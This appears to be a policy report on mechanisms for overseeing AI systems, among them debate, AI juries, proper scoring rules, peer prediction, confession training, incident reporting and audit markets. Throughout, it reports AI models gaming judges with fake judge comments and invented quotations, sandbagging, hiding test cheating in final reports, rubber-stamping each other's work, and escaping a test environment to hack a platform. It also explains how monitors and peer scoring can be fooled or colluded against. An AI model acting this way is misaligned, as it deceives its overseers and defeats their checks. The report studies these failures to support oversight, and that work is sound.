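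Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the answers got worse. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by the time training was 30% complete these appeared about 90% of the time. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. It then stayed near that peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer with no answer key can't tell when a model has started to get worse, or therefore when to stop training.

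Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The designers arrived at these limits through careful iteration rather than deriving them from a theorem. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

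The rewards had a strong effect on behaviour. In one version the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but Bob still nitpicked, just as it did under a more adversarial instruction. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and Alice learned to solve the problems. These results are encouraging for mechanism design, which assumes that participants respond to payoffs, although overriding an instruction in a prompt is a milder test than overriding an aim that a model has learned.

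However, the rewards were for convincing the judge. The researchers also tried a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply offset much of the damage. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the usual judge of the true verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved only slowly, although another test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Arguing for the true verdict gave only a small advantage here, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

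### Judges that stop checking

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without any training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared consultancy, in which the proposer argued unopposed, to debate, in which a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. They scored the judges with macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

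| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
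| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by making judges less willing to accept wrong answers. In the other two, the judges did less checking of their own after a critic had spoken. They treated the critic's objection as evidence and summarised it without testing it.

The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both conditions failed in the same pairings, so the five pairings can't show which matters more. The three successful pairings involved the most capable models, and the problem may shrink as judges improve. An operator can also measure both conditions before relying on debate by running debates on questions with known answers.

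Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. For a single verdict, one independent critique may be enough. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a rebuttal helped only when they had weakened the judge.

### Human judges and slanted arguments

The largest recent test with human judges is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It analysed 507 judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

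Among judges who read a debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single AI adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started below 50%, and random guessing would also have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. The improvement seems to be real, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time.

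AI judges did better on the same questions before any debate, presumably because many had been trained on the facts. Debate then had mixed effects, raising GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowering that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Rhetoric can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most versions, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The uncertainty is wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the data don't establish an effect for any single device.

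Liu and colleagues kept only the slanted debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect than they measured. But training would apply a similar filter, because a debater rewarded for winning will keep using whatever has worked on the judge.

Checking facts independently may not protect judges either. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), freelancers who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The setup was simpler than debate, with no opponent to point out what the freelancers had missed. In an earlier pilot, people who saw brief arguments for both sides were right 73% of the time, no better than the 75% that the AI system scored alone.

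### Juries whose members make the same mistakes

An obvious fix is to use several judges. Voudouris and colleagues, whom Carro and colleagues cite, argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could make judges harder to exploit. Suppose that in the earlier example there are three judges, each of whom independently errs 1% of the time. Their majority then errs 0.03% of the time, and an honest Alice's chance of failing over 191 runs drops from 85% to under 6%.

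Independence is a strong assumption. *RoPoLL* (2026) explains that AI models learn from overlapping material, and gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical correlation between judges in juries of different models. With a correlation of 0.5, the majority of three in the example errs 0.84% of the time, and an honest Alice still fails about 80% of the time.

That figure uses the same kind of statistical model that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) fitted to real AI juries. When several votes came from one model, the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. A jury of five votes from the smallest model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three scored 89.61%, barely above the best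 single judge's 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from expanding AI panels from three judges to seven. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, discussion made them worse, and judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. But discussion improved panels of seven with different models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Diversity may help, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

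Human juries look more promising. In the same study, groups reached 62.5% after a debate by majority vote and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. People seem to make more varied mistakes than copies of a model do. But a device that sways most people in the same direction, as those in the detective stories did on average, creates correlated errors even among strangers. A debater with enough practice would look for such devices.

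UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has proposed debate rules that account for the judge's errors. If the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which, the protocol could let Bob overrule the judge on any set of questions up to that fraction. Alice then wins only if her argument holds up whichever questions the judge gets wrong, at least if both debaters have unlimited computing power.

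No one has settled which questions to count when measuring a judge's error rate. A judge who is wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions is wrong on 10,000 of them. If trained debaters learn to steer every argument towards those 10,000, the judge could be wrong every time, even though the error rate on the full million is still 1%. The operator has a record of the questions that debaters bring to the judge. It could send a sample to a team of experts with more time and compare the verdicts, much as a sales-ratio study compares property assessments with sale prices. This would reveal some of the judge's errors, but not those that the experts share.

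### Putting the six questions to debate

Debate's main weakness is that it uses the judge's verdict as a proxy for whether a claim is true. Researchers could tell when the judge was wrong about mathematics problems and detective stories because the answers were known. Developers most want to use debate on questions without known answers, where a persuasive error may look just like a success.

Debate is stronger on enforcement, at least during training, because a program automatically converts each verdict into a reward, whereas Taipei's land office had to find the money to buy a plot. Once a system is in use, though, a verdict against one of its answers has no effect unless someone decides to withhold the answer or delay a release, and the proofs don't cover that decision.

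In a debate, correction doesn't depend on the injured party's money or skill, because the rules reward the critic for objecting. In Cook County, by contrast, nobody complains when a home is under-assessed. A critic can still miss an error, and Elasky and colleagues found that critics erred mostly by agreeing with wrong answers. The people who later rely on such an answer take no part in the debate and may never learn that they have grounds to complain.

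Participation is close to minimal, with only two debaters, which often share one underlying model. Because their rewards are opposed, they gain nothing by colluding within a single debate. They may still share blind spots, and if the critic concedes, the judge hears only one side. Using a critic from a different developer would probably help, but Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a fixed outside critic did no better than the baseline. The critic may therefore have to train alongside its opponent.

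As for participant error, Li and colleagues' protocol requires little more of Bob than a calculation and a random draw, which an ordinary program could perform. Alice has the harder task of finding a sturdy split at every level. None of the experiments above used this protocol. Their debaters argued freely, and in Kenton's, bluffing and nitpicking were often effective moves against that judge rather than mistakes. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often debaters would follow the strategy recommended in the proof.

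An operator's departures from the design may be the hardest to assess from outside. A developer chooses the judge, the word limits, the sensitivity limit and the number of runs, and can change any of them after an inconvenient result. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) explicitly treat debate as mechanism design and assume that the judge can commit to a published rule. They describe a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each. One economist has 32 to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more.

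One proposed method is to publish a random ranking of every possible set of four examples and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supported economist has 35,960 possible sets and the other has 70, so the wrong side wins only about 0.2% of the time. But the ranking has nothing to do with how good the examples are, so a politician who has just read a striking one will be tempted to ignore it. Economists who expect this will submit their most striking examples instead of their highest-ranked set.

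An operator can also depart from the rule through neglect. Yang and colleagues ran debates between pairs of AI judges, and some pairs became far more accurate by the end. But whenever the software couldn't read a judge's verdict in the opening round, it recorded a vote for answer A. It didn't save the original replies or count these failures, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

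## Scoring rules that reward honest reports

A debate relies on a judge to pick the winner, whereas a scoring rule uses a formula to calculate a reward from a stated probability and the eventual outcome. The rule is proper if nobody can raise their expected reward by stating a probability they don't believe.

Suppose an AI monitor believes there is a 70% chance that a program has a security flaw, and engineers will later find out whether it does. A simple rule sets the reward equal to the probability the monitor gave to the actual outcome, so a report of 70% scores 0.7 if there is a flaw and 0.3 if there isn't. A quadratic rule sets the reward to 1 minus the square of the error, so the same report scores 0.91 or 0.51. The table gives the monitor's average reward for several reported probabilities.

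| Stated probability | Simple rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The monitor does best by claiming to be certain under the simple rule and by stating 70% under the quadratic rule. In general, the quadratic rule gives a monitor that believes *p* and states *q* an average score of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *q*)². The monitor's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*.

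Small lies reduce the reward only slightly, since stating 60% lowers the average by only 0.01. A designer can increase this penalty by multiplying every reward by a thousand, which takes no extra resources if the rewards are numbers in a training program. But the rule still needs an outcome to compare with the statement, and overseers often want honest reports on questions where no outcome will become available, such as whether a model tried its hardest in a test.

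### Scoring one report against another

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it predicts another participant's report. A diner who disliked a restaurant has some reason to expect that the next diner will dislike it too. The operator converts her review into the forecast that an honest diner who wrote that review would make about the next one, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule when the next review arrives. If everyone starts from the same beliefs about restaurants, honest reviewing is an equilibrium, and the operator doesn't need to know whether the food was good.

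*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI systems on research in economic theory, describes two weaknesses of the method. The first is that it works only if a participant's private information helps predict the peer's report. One of the AI systems tried to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading, but the scheme scored each grader against a statistic built to be independent of what that grader knew. A grader who always gave the same mark would have done at least as well as an honest one, and the system's internal reviewer rejected the idea.

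The second weakness is that honesty is only one of many equilibria. If all diners write "good" regardless of the meal, each review predicts the next perfectly.

### How correlation lets a seller take everything

Crémer and McLean's 1988 mechanism shows how powerful correlated information can be. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at 10 or 4 with equal probability, and their values match 80% of the time. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 10 gains 6 when her rival's value is 4, which happens 20% of the time, so she gains 1.20 on average. A bidder with value 4 gains nothing.

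The seller now adds a side bet. Each bidder pays 1.60 if her rival bids 10, and receives 0.40 if her rival bids 4. A bidder with value 10 usually faces a rival who also has value 10, so she pays 1.20 on average and loses her whole gain. A bidder with value 4 breaks even. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, because a bidder's own bid doesn't affect her side bet.

Crémer and McLean proved that a seller can do this much more generally, provided that bidders with different values hold sufficiently different beliefs about their rivals. Bidders' values are correlated in many real auctions, so the result implies that sellers in those auctions could take nearly all of the bidders' gains. Sellers don't do this in practice, and economists have generally concluded that the result's premises are too strong.

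In the example, if the values match only 51% of the time, the side bet must charge 74.97 or pay 72.03, for a painting worth at most 10. The seller also has to know the figure exactly. If the true figure is 50%, a bidder with value 4 expects to lose 1.47 and does not take part.

### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems. In their model, the designer doesn't know an AI system's preferences or abilities. The system can understate its abilities but not overstate them, because it can fail a hacking test on purpose but can't pass one without the skill to break into a server.

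This asymmetry helps a developer who tests a system before setting its permissions, but only if more capable systems are also less biased, which the proof can't establish. In that case, the developer can do as well as if it knew each system's abilities and aims, because a system gains nothing by hiding an ability that would earn it wider permissions. If more capable systems are more biased, the developer would like to restrict exactly those that can pretend to be weak. Asking systems about themselves is then useless, and the best policy is to offer every system the same permissions.

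With several systems, the designer can also use what each believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with two agents and a state that is equally likely to be high or low. The agents could be two AI reviewers of a software release. In the high state, the release is sound and both reviewers find nothing wrong, which is a high signal. In the low state, the release has a fault and one reviewer, chosen at random, finds it, which is a low signal. The human wants to release only sound software, but both reviewers always prefer to release.

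A reviewer with a low signal is certain that its peer has a high one. A reviewer with a high signal thinks there is a two in three chance that its peer also has a high one. The mechanism assigns each report the corresponding belief and scores that belief with a quadratic rule.

| Own report | Score if the peer reports high | Score if the peer reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

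A reviewer with a high signal expects a payment of 5/9 if it reports honestly and 1/3 if it lies. A reviewer with a low signal expects 1 if it reports honestly and 7/9 if it lies, so honesty adds 2/9 in both cases. A second payment cancels each reviewer's preference for releases, and an infinite penalty deters reviewers from disobeying the mechanism's instruction, so the human gets the right decision every time.

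The general result covers any finite number of types and any behaviour the agents can carry out. It requires that no two types of an agent hold the same beliefs about the others, and that the designer multiply the scores by at least *M*/δ, where *M* is the most an agent could otherwise gain by lying and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. In the example, δ is 2/9. If the two beliefs were 66% and 67%, δ would be 0.0002, and the multiplier would have to be over a thousand times larger.

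### When the designer is wrong about what the agents believe

The following extension is the author's own. Suppose a reviewer that finds a fault isn't certain that its peer missed it. The designer still scores a low report as if the reviewer were certain.

| Real confidence that the peer's signal is high | Expected score, honest low report | Expected score, false high report | Gain from honesty | The same gain with scores multiplied by 100 |
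|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.78 | +0.22 | +22.2 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.71 | +0.09 | +8.9 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 | −4.4 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.18 | −17.8 |

The reviewer expects a higher reward from lying once its confidence falls below 5/6. The mechanism accepts only two forecasts, 2/3 and 1, and the quadratic rule gives a higher expected reward for whichever is closer to the reviewer's belief, so the threshold is their midpoint. Larger rewards don't fix this, because they also multiply the reward for lying. If the reviewer lies and its peer keeps reporting honestly, the mechanism receives two high reports every time, approves every release, and is right only half the time.

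The mechanism can fail even without an error about beliefs. Suppose one reviewer always reports high and the other always reports low, whatever they find. Switching would reduce the first reviewer's payoff from 1/9 to −1 and the second's from 1 to 7/9, so neither has a reason to switch. This is an equilibrium in which the reports contain no information and nothing is ever released. Bergemann and colleagues say they don't seek to rule out bad equilibria robustly, and leave that for future work.

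Two reviewers that both always report high would each earn 7/9, while honest reporting earns an average of 2/3. But either reviewer could earn more by switching to low reports while the other kept reporting high, so the arrangement is unstable between independent agents. It may be more stable between copies of one model, if training changes both at once.

### Beliefs, penalties and independence

An operator would have to supply three things that the proof assumes. The hardest to supply is a correct list of what every type of agent believes about the others. An auctioneer can study past bids, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems, and Bergemann and colleagues concede that present systems may not hold sophisticated beliefs about one another. One remedy is to ask agents to report their beliefs too. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 has participants answer a question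 and also predict how others will answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies this approach to models that tell users what they want to hear.

The operator also needs unlimited rewards and penalties. It can easily assign very large numbers, but some common training methods rescale rewards to a standard spread, so multiplying every reward by a thousand has no effect. An infinite penalty for disobedience amounts to physically blocking the action, and an operator who could do that reliably would already have solved much of the problem.

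Some penalties would also harm the operator. In the mechanism described in the opening section, a weak monitor reports a stronger system's bias, and the report determines the stronger system's rewards. A false report leads the stronger system to take an extreme action that is even worse for the monitor than the human's choice. If the right action always lies between 0 and 1 and the monitor's own bias is at most 0.1, the mechanism must permit actions of about 1.56 and −0.56. These actions almost never occur in the proof, but a real operator would have to leave a dangerous action available to deter false reports.

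Finally, the agents must differ in the way the designer expects. Another of the paper's mechanisms rewards two agents with opposing biases according to the gap between their actions. With biases of 1 and −1, a suitable setting reduces each agent's error from 1 to 0.1, but the designer has to know how the two biases are related. If both biases are 1, as they might be in two copies of a model, the actions agree and the same rewards don't reduce either agent's error (this report's calculation).

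Bergemann and colleagues also call their framework static. They suggest studying cases where a developer redesigns the mechanism after seeing what the agents do, and cases where an agent does not know whether it is in a test or in use.

A fixed mechanism also has nobody with the authority to revise it. Medicare could drop its median price because Congress and the agency had authority over the rules. In the model, the designer chooses the rewards once, and no institution decides when they have stopped working or who may replace them. The drawback of adding one is that an agent that expects a revision has a reason to consider what its reports will teach the reviser. Britain handled this in its spectrum auction by announcing beforehand the circumstances in which it could cancel it. An AI developer could do the same for its scoring rules.

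### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested peer scoring on real models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). The mechanism's designer doesn't need to know the participants' beliefs, because another model, called the expert, supplies the forecasts. The expert estimates the probability of participant B's answer, reads participant A's answer, and then estimates the probability again. A's score is the increase in the natural logarithm of that probability. If the estimate rises from 10% to 40%, A's score is 1.39, and if it falls from 10% to 5%, A's score is −0.69.

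The first of their two theorems assumes, unrealistically by their own account, that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs. Under that assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. Their second theorem instead assumes a large and varied population. With four possible answers, moderate disagreement (both of the theorem's measures of variability set to 1), a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, its formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts, whereas the experiments mostly used a handful. The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer may be enough, but the proof doesn't cover smaller groups.

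In their main training test, Qiu and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer score, which recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rankings by a 7-billion-parameter judge did worse. In further tests, judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still worked at a hundredfold size difference. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert too weak to solve a problem relies more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer damages its forecast more.

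That pattern is less regular than it sounds. The table shows how often an honest copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, outscored a copy told to deceive.

| Expert | Questions on which honesty scored higher |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |

With the third expert, the mechanism favoured deception. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which is sensible but assumes that the same expert will also work for questions whose answers are unknown. Peer scores also correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), but not in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

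In the most serious failure, lies scored higher than honest answers when two or three of the four participants were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher, though the results became inconsistent when three participants were deceptive. The theorems cover one participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave the question of collusion open.

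Agents' reviews of each other's work may become unreliable even without deliberate collusion. *PROVE* (2026) cites an experiment in which paired agents began approving each other's work without the required evidence in 93.6% of runs.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to reward honesty without a peer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first does a task and then writes a second output, the confession, listing what the task required and whether the answer complied. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps its task reward even if it cheated, so admitting to cheating during training doesn't reduce its reward.

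The argument is that honesty is the easier way to get a high score, even though the judge can still make mistakes. If the judge accepts a false confession half the time, an honest one scores higher on average as long as the judge confirms it more than half the time. A model that cheated deliberately can usually point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for all possible faults.

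The OpenAI team tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write alternating sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that didn't have that many words, and the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers. Yet training the confessions with the same judge raised their accuracy to nearly 100%.

In other tests, training made models that had misbehaved more likely to say that they had failed an objective. Training made little difference when models had behaved well, since their reports were already mostly accurate. Results seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, where scoring above a threshold would stop the model's release. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. That omission matters because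 the motive distinguishes sandbagging from incompetence.

Models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had knowingly cheated. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer the form's questions honestly but omit any problem the questions don't cover. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training alters the weights the model uses for its ordinary work and could in theory harm that work. The paper instead puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its task.

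Without such training, models are less likely to disclose a problem when they have cheated. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions programming tasks in which a faulty test contradicted the instructions. After correction for missed cases, about 83% of final reports mentioned the conflict when the agent hadn't cheated, and 51% when it had. In a similar experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), only 72 of 264 cheating episodes ended with a clear explanation to the user. One model dropped a rule that the instructions required and then reported that "all five tests pass". The models volunteered these reports and might have admitted cheating more often if asked directly.

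Direct questions also produce false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions to four traits that nobody had trained into it, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question, and one harmless control model made up a specific, sinister-sounding goal.

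False confessions matter most where misconduct is rare. Suppose 1% of answers involve cheating and a model confesses to 90% of those. If it also confesses falsely on 20% of the honest answers, only about 4% of its confessions are true. If it confesses falsely on 2% of them, about 31% are true. A judge can separate true confessions from false ones by checking each, but this requires the evidence that confessions were supposed to make unnecessary.

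The reward structure also protects a confession only during training. A developer who learns from a confession that a model cheats will try to train the cheating away, which is the purpose of eliciting confessions. A system that understood this and wanted to keep its behaviour would have a reason not to confess, just as a buyer has a reason to hide what she would pay from a seller who sets tomorrow's price. The published tests don't show whether models with that motive would still confess.

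### Companies and employees as reporters

Governments face the same problem with AI companies, which usually know about an incident first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover incident reporting.

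In the first prominent case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said that the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked for a stronger law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that future incidents may not be.

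A wider threshold wouldn't by itself give companies a financial reason to report. SB 53, as passed in 2025, caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a report would cost a company $5 million in lost business, that fine alone wouldn't change its decision, even if the state were sure to find out. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may be a stronger incentive. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

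Companies sometimes report voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The behaviour included hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026). These reports are useful evidence, but OpenAI chose what to include, and the number of published reports can't show how many incidents went unreported.

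Employees can report information that a company leaves out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of whistleblowers it protects. American securities law protects whistleblowers and also pays them 10 to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed a million dollars. Thirty percent of SB 53's largest single fine would be 300,000 dollars, which is little to someone risking a career and shares in an AI company. To copy the securities scheme, a legislature would have to raise the fines or pay rewards from another source.

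### The six questions for scores, confessions and incident reports

| Weak point | Peer scores | Confessions | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy measurement | Another system's answer stands in for the truth | A judge's opinion stands in for honesty | The company decides whether an event meets the threshold |
| Unenforced consequences | Small if software pays the rewards, large if the proof needs infinite penalties | Small in training | Large, since a regulator can't fine an omission it never discovers |
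| Unequal access to correction | An honest minority loses points and has no appeal | Nobody reviews faults that the form leaves out | People harmed may not know that an AI system was involved |
| Thin or colluding participation | Severe when participants are copies | One model and one judge, which may share blind spots | Few companies, all with an interest in a high threshold |
| Operator departure | The developer can change the expert or the scale | The developer can use a confession against the model later | A regulator can interpret the threshold loosely |
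| Participant error | A model may misjudge its peers | Confused models miss faults, and some invent them | Staff may not recognise an event as reportable |

Peer scoring differs from debate most sharply in how errors can be corrected. A debater who is alone in being right can still point to the faulty line of a program, but peer scoring doesn't allow this because its formula compares answers without examining the reasons for disagreement. An operator could send the lowest-scoring answers to human experts, as well as the highest, to find out how often the outlier was right.

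Operators can also measure under-reporting by planting faults. If a developer inserts 200 known faults into the work that its models review, and the models report 120, it can estimate that they miss or conceal about 40% of faults. This estimate may be too low if the models can recognise planted faults, since they may report those and stay silent about the rest.

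## Audits bought and sold in a market

Planting faults helps a developer that wants to know how much its reviewers miss, but a regulator, customer or investor outside the company needs someone to inspect it. Governments employ few people who could inspect a leading AI developer, so several proposals would have private firms do it for a fee. Who pays them matters. In Cook County, the appraisals that commercial owners bought for their appeals came in at a median of 62% of the later sale price.

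### Licensed regulators, verifiers and insurers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out one such scheme in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government decides the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and AI companies must buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators compete for clients, which gives them a reason to invent cheaper and better tools, such as monitoring hardware or risk assessment methods. They aren't supposed to compete on how well they achieve the public goals. The government keeps that constant by checking their results.

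The scheme therefore depends on the government's ability to measure outcomes, which works much better for frequent accidents than for rare disasters. If strict oversight leaves a 0.5% chance of disaster each year and lax oversight leaves 2%, the lax regulator has an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years, against 95% for the strict one. In a later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that such markets won't work in all circumstances, but they want governments to make room for them quickly. They also cite support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry and in 2024 called for a market in AI testing companies.

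California has adopted a much weaker version. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one. An earlier draft would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, but under the final law an audit is only relevant, not conclusive, evidence in a case about harm. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

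SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has another year to publish its criteria, so California has no designated organisations yet. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the law's supporters expect outside assessments to show whether safeguards work as intended. The law doesn't include a duty to buy regulation from somebody, which gave Hadfield and Clark's scheme its force.

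Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI promotes standards for what it calls frontier AI auditing, in which outsiders use secure access to a company's private information to verify its safety and security claims. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that some companies already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support a treaty between states. Brundage hopes that business customers, investors and insurers will demand such audits because they can't check the claims themselves.

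Insurers might also act as overseers. An insurer pays when things go wrong, so it should want accurate audits and charge careless companies more. A small market exists, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which started in 2025 and combines a safety standard, audits against it, and insurance for businesses that use AI agents. But in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

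An insurer also cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. A developer might have a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm and a policy that pays out at most $100 million. An inspection programme that costs $5 million and halves the chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, but the insurer wouldn't pay for it because it would save the insurer only $500,000. Insurance is a better fit for the everyday errors of a customer-service agent than for a catastrophe.

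### What a clean report is worth

An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the client. Let *L* be the profit it expects from keeping that client, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *F* the penalty that follows. Honest reporting is more profitable only if *qF* is greater than *L*. If the client is worth $1 million and one false report in twenty is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $20 million.

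SB 813 addresses the crudest form of the problem by barring audit fees that depend on the result. A company may still pay its auditor, at reasonable market rates, and may choose a different one next year. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors that misrepresent their findings, and losing the state's designation could be a heavy penalty for a firm with many clients. But the law doesn't require anybody to repeat an auditor's work, and a large *F* achieves little if *q* is close to zero.

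More competition can make this worse, because a company needs only one lenient auditor. If each auditor independently has a 10% chance of being willing to overlook a particular fault, a company that can choose between two has a 19% chance of finding one that will, and a company that can choose among ten has a 65% chance.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of this problem comes from Gujarat, India. Since the 1990s the state has required many polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

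The other factories continued under the old system. For the treated factories, the experiment changed four things over two years:

- the regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and leave a modest profit;
- independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' readings;
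- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

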